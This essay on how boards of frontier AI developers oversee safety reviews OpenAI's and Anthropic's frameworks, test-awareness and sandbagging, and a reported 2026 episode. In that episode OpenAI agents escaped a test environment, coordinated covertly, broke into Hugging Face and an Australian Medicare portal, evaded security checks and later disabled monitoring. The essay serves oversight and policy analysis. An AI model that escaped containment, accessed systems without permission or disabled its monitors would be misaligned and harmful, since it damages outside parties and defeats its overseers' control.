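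One of OpenAI's most reassuring results for Astra is hard to interpret. Staff gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests that resembled the original benchmark, while Astra never tried. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, and other tests support this. But a model that recognised the trap would also have left it alone, and the September 1 post doesn't give a figure for how often Astra recognised it.

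A director who hears that a model never attempted a behavior in testing should ask how many tests staff ran. If the model made no attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 similar tasks could produce about 300 attempts.

Testers often search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, Sol, so finding no such signs would be weaker evidence that Astra didn't suspect one. A good report would describe any other checks staff had made, such as comparing test results with the model's behaviour in real work. It would also warn directors if nobody had a reliable way to tell whether the model had recognised the tests.

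OpenAI's threshold system doesn't handle sandbagging well. The 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a "research category", meaning OpenAI wants better measurements of it but hasn't set High and Critical thresholds. A Capabilities Report could therefore correctly place a model below every threshold in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement while giving little evidence of whether the model had deliberately underperformed on those tests. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. A board paper should include that warning next to the score, because directors will naturally take the score as the company's best estimate.

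AI systems may help produce the report itself. Anthropic expects that very capable models might do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Directors could ask which results a model graded or summarised, and whether a person checked a sample of them.

### Before release

Most safety reports are timed to product launches, but a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. A model may spend weeks in training, practising tasks on computers that staff believe are isolated. Employees may then use it to write the company's own software.

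OpenAI's framework covers some of this period. It applies to agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they represent a substantial advance in capability. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, staff must choose when in that process to assess it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers the model. Directors who see only the resulting reports won't know which models the group left out.

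AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use a big improvement on the previous version, but argues that the framework mostly doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without such a standard, two directors could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the company had followed its framework.

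OpenAI's legal framework is narrower on this point. It covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI has since added the blocking alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before internal use. If directors received that result in time, they would learn more from it than from most of the system card, because it comes before staff give the model access to the company's systems.

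Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of some internal models, including any that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public and could either undermine human control or greatly speed up research. The deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that a model fits this description. If staff start using a model on March 1 and the company makes the determination on March 20, it has until April 19 to publish, seven weeks after use began. A later determination would push the deadline back.

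The next Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions to deploy such models internally between reports still appear reasonable. That could help directors spot a pattern of hasty decisions, but it would come too late for them to stop the first one. Anthropic's regular briefings for the LTBT may come earlier, since they cover training and capability tests. The policy commits Anthropic to briefing the trust but doesn't mention similar regular briefings for the whole board.

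A board could rely less on launch dates by asking for a monthly list of every advanced model in training or internal use. For each model, the list would give the systems it can reach, the date and result of its latest safety test, and any changes since then. A director could read the list in ten minutes most months. A new model with access to the company's source code and no recent safety test would stand out, even if management had no plans to release it.

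### Disclosures that would reveal what directors see

Outsiders currently have little information by which to judge AI companies. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it's hard to judge how well an AI company is governed because the law doesn't require it to publish much. Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation also appointed to the SSC, wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

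Disagreement among staff is especially hard to verify. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni said that OpenAI had dismissed them the previous week. Korbak had worked on why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, and Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their account, and they acknowledged that other versions were circulating. The letter doesn't show that the SSC had missed their technical findings, and OpenAI published the decline in Astra's monitorability. But if staff are afraid to put objections in writing, even a committee that reads every document will see less disagreement than there is.

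Developers could publish several facts after each major release without exposing anything useful to attackers:

- **When the papers arrived.** The company could give the dates on which directors received the capability results and the safeguards assessment, and the date on which executives made their decision. Outsiders could then tell whether directors had a chance to object.
- **What the papers contained.** It could state whether directors got the full reports that the internal reviewers used or a shorter version, and who wrote the shorter version.
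- **Whether anyone disagreed.** It could report how many internal reviewers opposed the recommendation, whether executives departed from it, and whether directors read the objections in the reviewers' own words.
- **How uncertain the results were.** It could confirm that directors saw the range of plausible results, any tests that staff had discarded, and the evidence on whether the model recognised the tests.
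- **When directors heard about internal use.** It could publish the number of days between a model's first internal deployment and the first report on it to directors.

An auditor would need to check these statements against the committee's records, since a company could otherwise call a ten-page summary a full report. Management could also send directors 600 pages the night before a meeting and truthfully say that the directors had received everything. Publishing the dates of delivery and of the meeting would reveal this, and an auditor could check the minutes for questions about material deep in the report.

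## What directors learned of incidents, and when

In late May 2026, OpenAI employees saw an agent using the internet without permission. More than six weeks later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published a timeline of these events, much of it accurate to the minute, but it does not include when directors first heard about any of them. The earliest public sign that directors knew is from July 21, the day OpenAI told the public.

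### Three warnings before the break-in

The agents got out of their test environment by exploiting flaws in supporting software that OpenAI ran inside it. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes three occasions when staff noticed something wrong before the break-in.

The first was around May 26. During training, agents had begun leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw an agent do both. On the same day, agents in unrelated research used credentials that other people had exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, and doesn't say whether the team noticed the repository. If it did, a report to directors that week could have named Hugging Face, which agents attacked in July.

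On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The agents' heavy use crashed the service on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, the software's developer, about the flaw the agents had used. Cyber tests restarted on July 7, and agents regained internet access on July 8.

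OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, says the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. If those leaders didn't know about it, directors are unlikely to have learned of it through management.

The two documents differ slightly on how bad this was. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". A committee investigating the failure would want to know which OpenAI meant, because "could have" suggests staff may have followed rules that were too weak, while "should have" suggests someone may have broken a rule. Sabin (2026) takes the harsher reading in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, saying the company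 missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, report that two employees had also emailed top executives a more general warning months before the break-in, because they thought OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. DT Next's longer reprint of the same New York Times story says the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. It adds that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

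The employees were right about at least one gap. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on the tests that led to the break-in. The company later worked out that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

Management could have given directors an accurate but misleading report on monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring many of its largest training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal coding agents. That alone would probably have reassured a director. To find the gap, the director would have had to ask which models were running without monitors and what those models could do.

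### From the break-in to the public announcement

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to Metz and Stone, the agents carried out much of it within 13 hours. A committee that meets quarterly can't supervise an event that short, and even one that could meet the next morning would have been too late to stop most of it.

Hugging Face's own security team found and contained the intruding agents, then announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* cites a Reuters report that someone had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible.

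On July 19, an alert about a different part of the agents' activity, inside OpenAI's own network, prompted an investigation. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

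Nobody at OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face before July 20. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the board's Safety and Security Committee on new infrastructure controls and their effects. The committee therefore apparently heard about the break-in within about a day of management discovering it, faster than the boards of Equifax or Yahoo heard about their breaches.

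It is unclear what "regularly" means one day after the discovery. It may describe a schedule of briefings that had just begun, or it could mean that the committee had been hearing about infrastructure since the July 5 incident. In the second case, directors may have known before the tests restarted that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date and subject of the first briefing.

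### What the committee oversaw

Three days after the announcement, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On July 28, OpenAI added that it would take the review's results to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group.

The technical report says less about directors than these statements do. It says the teams responding to the incident reported regularly to "executive leadership". It mentions the SSC only near the end, where it says that the investigation and repairs went through the company's usual safety governance and that the committee provides independent oversight. It doesn't say how often the committee met, whether its members spoke to the team that saw the agent in May, or whether they asked for any changes. The accompanying blog post doesn't mention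 the board at all.

OpenAI also had two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study how the agents behaved. They published a 91-page report, but Fortune (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. That week included the break-in but not the three earlier warnings or the company's later response. Directors could learn from the report why agents cooperated, but not why news of the message board was not passed up the company. OpenAI said it was still reviewing that question itself.

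The narrow scope was reasonable for a study of the agents. But the people who had missed the warnings were, in effect, reviewing why they had missed them. The SSC could have hired its own investigator and started the review period in May.

OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts were retained to assist its outside counsel. This common arrangement may let OpenAI claim legal privilege over some of the findings. Stockholders or officials who later ask what the experts told the board could then have trouble finding out.

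Directors also needed updates, because the first account of an incident is often incomplete. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. On July 28 it said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. By September it was dealing with another government's complaint.

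### Australia, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI agents had also got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review story, cites the Australian government as saying that OpenAI did not report the hack for 84 days. OpenAI told the government on September 10, which would date the hack to June 18, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

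That figure includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the hack and the time it then took to report it. If discovery took weeks, that would be a failure of monitoring, which directors could address by asking about unmonitored models. If OpenAI discovered the hack early and waited to report it, that would be a decision by someone at the company. Directors would want to know who made it and whether the SSC, which was already overseeing a review of rogue agents, heard about it at the time.

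Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Google made a disclosure in September, and Anthropic made another in October. DT Next says that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge, so managers had nothing to report to directors at the time.

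The table counts the delays from the start of each event.

| Event | Developer noticed | Directors heard | Developer told the affected party | Public heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, May 26 | At about the same time | No published date | Mostly internal | In August, more than two months later |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 | 8 days (alert), 9 days (link to Hugging Face) | No published date, but apparently within 10 days | 9 days, after Hugging Face had found the break-in itself | 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 days from OpenAI |
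| Medicare portal, June 18 | Within 84 days | Unclear | 84 days | About 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | By July 30 | Unclear | Unclear | At least three months for the earliest |

The column for directors has the fewest entries, although it would be the easiest for a company to fill, because the date of a committee briefing is in the minutes. By contrast, working out when an agent first got into someone else's computer can take weeks of forensic work.

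ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. If that count is fair, the main question for the SSC is now how many of the 80 it heard about, and whether anyone told it there was a pattern.

### California's reporting threshold

Like the SEC's deadline for cyber incidents, a duty to tell a regulator can also push news up to directors. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

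- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

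California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below this threshold. The first three kinds of incident are easy to rule out, since nobody was reported hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is harder to rule out because, according to Metz and Stone, METR and Redwood found that the agents tried to avoid automated security checks at both companies. The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, but the test wasn't designed to see whether they would deceive OpenAI. Whether the incident qualifies may depend on whether it showed a "materially" higher catastrophic risk, and the Act doesn't specify how much higher the risk must be.

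A later discovery looks closer to the fourth kind, because it involved ordinary internal work rather than a test designed to bring out deception. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But an agent could switch off a monitor without deceiving anyone, for example to stop a process that was slowing its task.

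The threshold therefore covers disasters much better than warning signs. In June and early July, when a report could still have prevented the break-in, OpenAI had no injury or large loss to report. SB 53 also lets the developer decide first whether an incident qualifies, much as listed companies decide whether a cyber incident is material. It requires the developer to report incidents to the state, but not to the board. Directors do receive staff disclosures through a separate channel under the Act, but only quarterly, so a disclosure made in late May might not have reached them until late August.

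### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice gives them five days to make a first report about a serious cybersecurity breach. That deadline would have been July 25 if counted from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

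However, most of these duties apply to models a company has put on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI built it for internal research and never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, had a smaller part: its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset.

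A report limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would give the AI Office an incomplete account of a single break-in. If briefings to the directors of OpenAI Ireland follow the legal boundary, they could also cover the released model but omit the more dangerous one.

### Congress and the California lawsuit

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the July incidents. OpenAI was also talking to US officials voluntarily. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, a spokesperson said in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities and been open with them about its findings. Such conversations can be useful, but the company decides when they start and what they cover.

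Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that the underlying problem is that developers largely decide for themselves how to test their models and disclose incidents. He calls the break-in a "foreseeable governance failure rooted in private decision-making". Because OpenAI chose the test and turned off the safeguards, he wants Congress to replace that discretion with enforceable standards.

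California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. The state relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it doesn't have to show that the break-in met SB 53's threshold. It wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the practices it objects to. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

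The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, whose SSC oversees the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If the case reaches discovery, the state could request the SSC's minutes and learn when the committee was first briefed.

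Bonta said that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Under Delaware law, a red flag has to reach a director. The warnings described above reached an internal team, on-call staff and some executives, but there is no public evidence that any reached a director before July 20. Marcus (2026) writes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the board should be liable if it does nothing about the management that let this happen. Under Delaware law, that claim would be weak for the period before the break-in but stronger for anything later, because the directors have known since July that agents can escape and that staff had failed to pass on the signs.

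### How the three views fit the record

OpenAI's leaders passed the news on quickly once they understood it. They connected their agents to the break-in on July 20, told Hugging Face the same day, and were apparently briefing the SSC by the next day. People who think management's reports are enough can argue that the earlier failure was between the on-call staff and the leaders, so it is management's job to fix it by improving its internal reporting. The two employees' emails weaken this argument. If the New York Times account is right, executives knew that staff thought monitoring was inadequate and decided to carry on because of the release schedule. Directors could have questioned that decision if they had known about it.

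The emails and the May sighting are the best evidence in this episode for giving directors their own sources. Employees already had the important facts, so no new test or outside expert was needed to find them. An internal auditor who read the June 27 alert might have asked whether anyone had seen agents exchange messages before, and found the team that had. But the auditor would have had only ten days before the tests restarted. A routine audit would probably have come too late, as would an embedded evaluator working on a different model.

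The evidence is mixed on whether the main safeguard should be outside the company. Hugging Face, an outsider, caught the agents and was the first to tell the public, but public authorities mostly heard late. Australia waited 84 days, SB 53 didn't require a report on the best-known incident, and California is still trying to establish the facts. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. This is a good argument for stronger reporting laws, but it doesn't show that officials were better informed than directors under the current ones.

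### OpenAI's changes to incident response

OpenAI is rewriting its rules for incidents in which a model acts against its instructions. The August technical report lists four changes:

- triggers, graded by severity, for passing a concern upwards;
- a procedure for handling concerns, whether they come from automated monitors or from employees;
- a clearer list of the teams that must respond;
- clearer authority over decisions such as pausing a test, telling affected parties and approving a restart.

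Monitors now automatically page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On June 27, before this rule existed, the on-call staff could let the test continue because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

None of the four changes requires anyone to notify a director or the SSC. The committee may have its own arrangements with management, but the published plan only provides for notifying executives and responders.

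### A rule for telling directors

OpenAI's planned triggers would be a good start for a rule on which incidents staff report to the board. They include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security. Staff can recognise these events without judging how serious they are. On June 27, the on-call staff assessed the situation and decided that the test could continue, so a rule that covered only "severe" incidents would not have led them to tell directors.

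Attempts are too common to report one by one, since models often look for shortcuts in tests. Directors could get a weekly count of attempts and an immediate notice when:

- a model reaches a network, account or system that it had no permission to use;
- agents that should be working separately start to cooperate;
- a model disables or evades a monitor;
- anyone outside the company is affected;
- staff want to restart a test or training run that they stopped for security reasons;
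- an executive rejects a written warning about monitoring or containment.

The deadline could be 24 hours after any employee sees the event. Counting from when leaders understand an incident would have changed nothing in July, because they understood it only on July 20. Early notices will contain mistakes, so staff should include what they don't yet know in each one and send updates until the investigation closes.

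Notice of an incident should go to a named person, with a named substitute. At OpenAI, the natural recipient is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, with another member as backup. At Anthropic, it could be either member of the safety and risk committee. Whoever is running the response should send the notice directly, with a copy to the chief executive. If the executives who make daily security decisions have to approve the notice, they can delay news about their own choices.

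Under this rule, Kolter would have heard about the May sighting by about May 27, roughly 45 days before the break-in. A second notice would have arrived by June 28 and a third by July 6, the day before the tests restarted. After the second notice, he could have asked whether anyone had seen the agents exchange messages before, and after the third, who had approved the restart and what had happened to the messages.

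He might still have accepted the answers. By July 6 OpenAI had rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw it knew about, and the agents then found a different one. The SSC's power to halt releases might not have covered an internal test. The rule would have given directors three chances to intervene, but they might not have used any of them well.

The number of notices should be manageable. If all 80 incidents in Bonta's count had happened within six months, Kolter would have received about three notices a week, and most could have been a paragraph long. Legal caution may be the bigger obstacle, because every notice is a potential red flag and a company's lawyers might prefer that directors receive fewer, vaguer ones. But a record of warnings and management's replies can protect directors, as it did at Marriott.

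Someone also has to check that the notices arrive. Internal audit could compare them with the company's incident log every month and tell the committee directly about any that were late or missing. It should also review closed alerts that produced no incident report, because an entry like the one on June 27 might otherwise never appear in the log.

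## How far directors' time and expertise go

Notifying directors promptly about an incident helps only if they have time to read the notice and know enough to ask a good question. Directors of large companies spend about six hours a week on each board, and few have worked in AI.

### Hours, meetings and papers

Surveys give different figures for directors' hours, partly because they rely on directors' own estimates. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that the time independent directors spend on a board rose from under 250 hours a year to over 300 within a decade. Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) found an average of 242 hours at public companies, while another edition found 321. Most respondents to Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment* survey estimated that the job takes 20 to 40 days a year, or 40 to 60 for a board's chair. For a conscientious director,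 300 hours a year is therefore a reasonable figure.

S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times on average in the year covered by Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025), down from 8.1 a decade earlier. Audit committees met 8.1 times, compensation committees 5.6 and nominating committees 4.7. The audit committee figure is probably the best guide to how often a busy safety committee would meet, and it suggests a meeting every six or seven weeks.

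Most directors have other commitments. The average independent director in the S&P 500 sits on 2.1 public company boards, and 27% sit on three or four. Of the directors who joined these boards in the past year, 46% were still working, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026).

Board papers are long and getting longer. Law Debenture's *Board reporting* gives an average of 220 pages per meeting in 2025, up 27% since 2019. *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (Pantelides, 2025) puts the average at 294 pages for British businesses with revenue above £500 million, or nearly 600 a month including committee papers. American directors can receive 300 to more than 500 pages across a round of board and committee meetings, according to Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026).

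Pantelides estimates that directors read up to 30 pages of board papers an hour, so 294 pages would take almost ten hours. In practice they spend three or four, enough for about a third of the pages. The meeting lasts 3 hours and 48 minutes on average and covers 11 items, which leaves 21 minutes for each. Pantelides works for Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing board papers and so benefits if companies think theirs are too long. But in the survey that Governance Intelligence describes, half of the organisations said their directors had complained about length.

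### Seven system cards in six months

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company publishes a system card with every major release but doesn't always write a new Risk Report. Between Risk Reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how a new model changes the company's view of its risks. A director who wanted to check that decision would probably start with the card.

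Anthropic published at least seven system cards in the six months to September 1, 2026. The cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 came out in the spring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 followed on May 28, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, the card for Sonnet 5 on June 30, and the one for Opus 5 on July 24. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1.

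The June 9 card has 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Sonnet 5's has about 145 and the September card about 210. The calculation below assumes 212 pages for each of the other four, the length *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) gives for a card from February. That makes 1,522 pages in all.

The table estimates six months of work for one member of a safety committee who reads everything once. The figures for the committee's papers and the length of its meetings are guesses.

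| Task | Assumption | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading system cards | 1,522 pages at 30 pages an hour | 51 |
| Reading board papers | Four meetings, 294 pages each, at the same speed | 39 |
| Reading committee papers | Four meetings, 100 pages each, at the same speed | 13 |
| Attending board meetings | Four, at 3 hours 48 minutes each | 15 |
| Attending committee meetings | Four, at two hours each | 8 |
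| Total | | 126 |

A director who works 300 hours a year has 150 hours in six months, so 24 would be left for everything else, including Risk Reports, incident notices, other committees and conversations with staff. The result depends heavily on reading speed. System cards are full of unfamiliar tests and statistics, and at 15 pages an hour they would take 101 hours, raising the total to 177.

Directors don't have to read every page, though. The September card has 27 pages on the model's welfare and about 40 on ordinary capabilities such as coding and office work. Its chapters on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and alignment take up 94 pages. If the other six cards have about as many pages on those three subjects, a director could read the relevant chapters in all seven in 22 hours, and the six-month total would fall to 98 hours.

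Reading only the summaries would take about an hour. The September card's four-page summary is fairly candid. It discloses that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. A director who had read nothing else could ask good questions about all three.

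Timing may be harder to manage than volume. The last five cards came out 12, 21, 24 and 39 days apart, while a committee that meets as often as an average audit committee meets about every 45 days. Governance Intelligence reports that more than half of organisations set their agendas at least four weeks ahead. For a June 10 meeting, such an agenda would have been set by May 13, before either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 came out. A safety committee therefore needs short meetings that follow the release schedule, or at least a rule that lets a new model displace items already on the agenda.

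### Who sits on the safety bodies

OpenAI's SSC has the most technical expertise. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has studied AI since the early 2000s and was head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when he was profiled in 2025 (O'Brien, 2025). His research includes ways of tricking language models into ignoring their safeguards, so he is unusually well placed to question the refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. But running a university department is a full-time job, which probably limited the time he could give the committee.

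Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models.

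Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining the board because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

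Such a director is unlikely to accept a reassuring slide without asking what evidence supports it. His resignation in protest would also be awkward for OpenAI, which gives him some influence beyond his vote. If nobody has left the committee since late 2025, it now has five members, and he and Kolter would need one more vote for a majority.

The appointment also shows how scarce this expertise is. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role, Christiano will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. CAISI therefore can't draw on his expertise in evaluations, which people who want the main safeguard to be outside the company could fairly regard as a loss.

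Retired general Paul Nakasone led US Cyber Command and later became the founding director of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University. He knows how skilled attackers work and how organisations respond to them, which is useful for judging a model like GPT-6 Astra. As of late 2025, the committee's other two members came from outside AI research. Adam D'Angelo is a software engineer who runs the question-and-answer company Quora, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive.

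Anthropic's safety and risk committee had no AI specialist when the company disclosed its members. Vas Narasimhan is a doctor who has run drug trials and dealt with regulators who can refuse to approve a product. He should be able to recognise a weak test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. But he also runs Novartis. Only 9% of independent directors in the S&P 500 are active chief executives, according to Spencer Stuart, and about half of the boards limit directors with full-time jobs to one or two other directorships. Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. He could test the claim that the company can't afford a delay, but he would need help to decide whether a model had deliberately underperformed.

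The LTBT's trustees include Ben Bernanke, an economist who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard professor of physics and astronomy. CNA notes that Stubbs belonged to one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. An experimental physicist knows how a measurement can go wrong, and that knowledge is relevant to capability tests even if the physicist has no background in AI.

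Anthropic could easily publish how often the trustees meet and how many hours they work. Choosing directors doesn't require weekly meetings, but the trustees also need time to read Risk Reports.

### Rules that ask for experts

US rules on financial expertise are the closest precedent for requiring a developer's board to include an AI expert. Since 2003, the SEC has required listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee has at least one "financial expert" and, if not, explain why. The expert must understand accounting standards and have relevant experience, but doesn't have to be an accountant; a former chief executive who supervised a finance chief can qualify. Under the rule, naming an expert doesn't reduce the duties of the other committee members.

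The Federal Reserve goes further, requiring bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a board risk committee that includes at least one member with experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. Such committees are rare where no rule requires them. Spencer Stuart found one at 57% of financial companies in the S&P 500 but at only 11% of the whole index. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* notes that elsewhere the audit committee usually oversees risk.

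Companies now name 29% of S&P 500 directors as audit committee financial experts. That is far more than the rule calls for, though many of these directors would have been on boards anyway. EY found that companies cited AI experience for only 5% of S&P 500 directors in 2026, up from 1% in 2022. The share of companies citing at least one such director rose from 11% to 37%. No rule defines AI experience, so these figures could include both researchers who have trained models and executives who have only bought a chatbot.

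A rule requiring frontier AI developers to disclose their directors' AI expertise, modelled on the SEC's dropped proposal on cybersecurity expertise, would cost little to follow, but its value would depend on how it defined an expert. Experience designing or reviewing tests of a model's dangerous capabilities should count, but having run a company that uses AI should not.

Directors without experience can learn, but they tend to learn from management. In *Board use of AI*, a spring 2026 survey by the accounting firm Deloitte, 77% of respondents said their board had used management briefings to improve its knowledge of AI in the past six months. Only 26% said it had brought in outside experts. The survey had just 69 responses, and most of the boards oversee companies that use AI rather than build it. At a frontier developer, the same habit would mean that executives were teaching directors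 how to judge the executives' own tests.

### Whether expert directors make a difference

In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied how share prices moved in the three days around the appointment of 702 outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, but not when the person had broader financial experience. The gains came mostly at companies that were already well governed. Investors apparently valued knowledge of the specific subject the committee oversees, which supports defining expertise narrowly. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, so the rise doesn't show whether the committees went on to find more errors.

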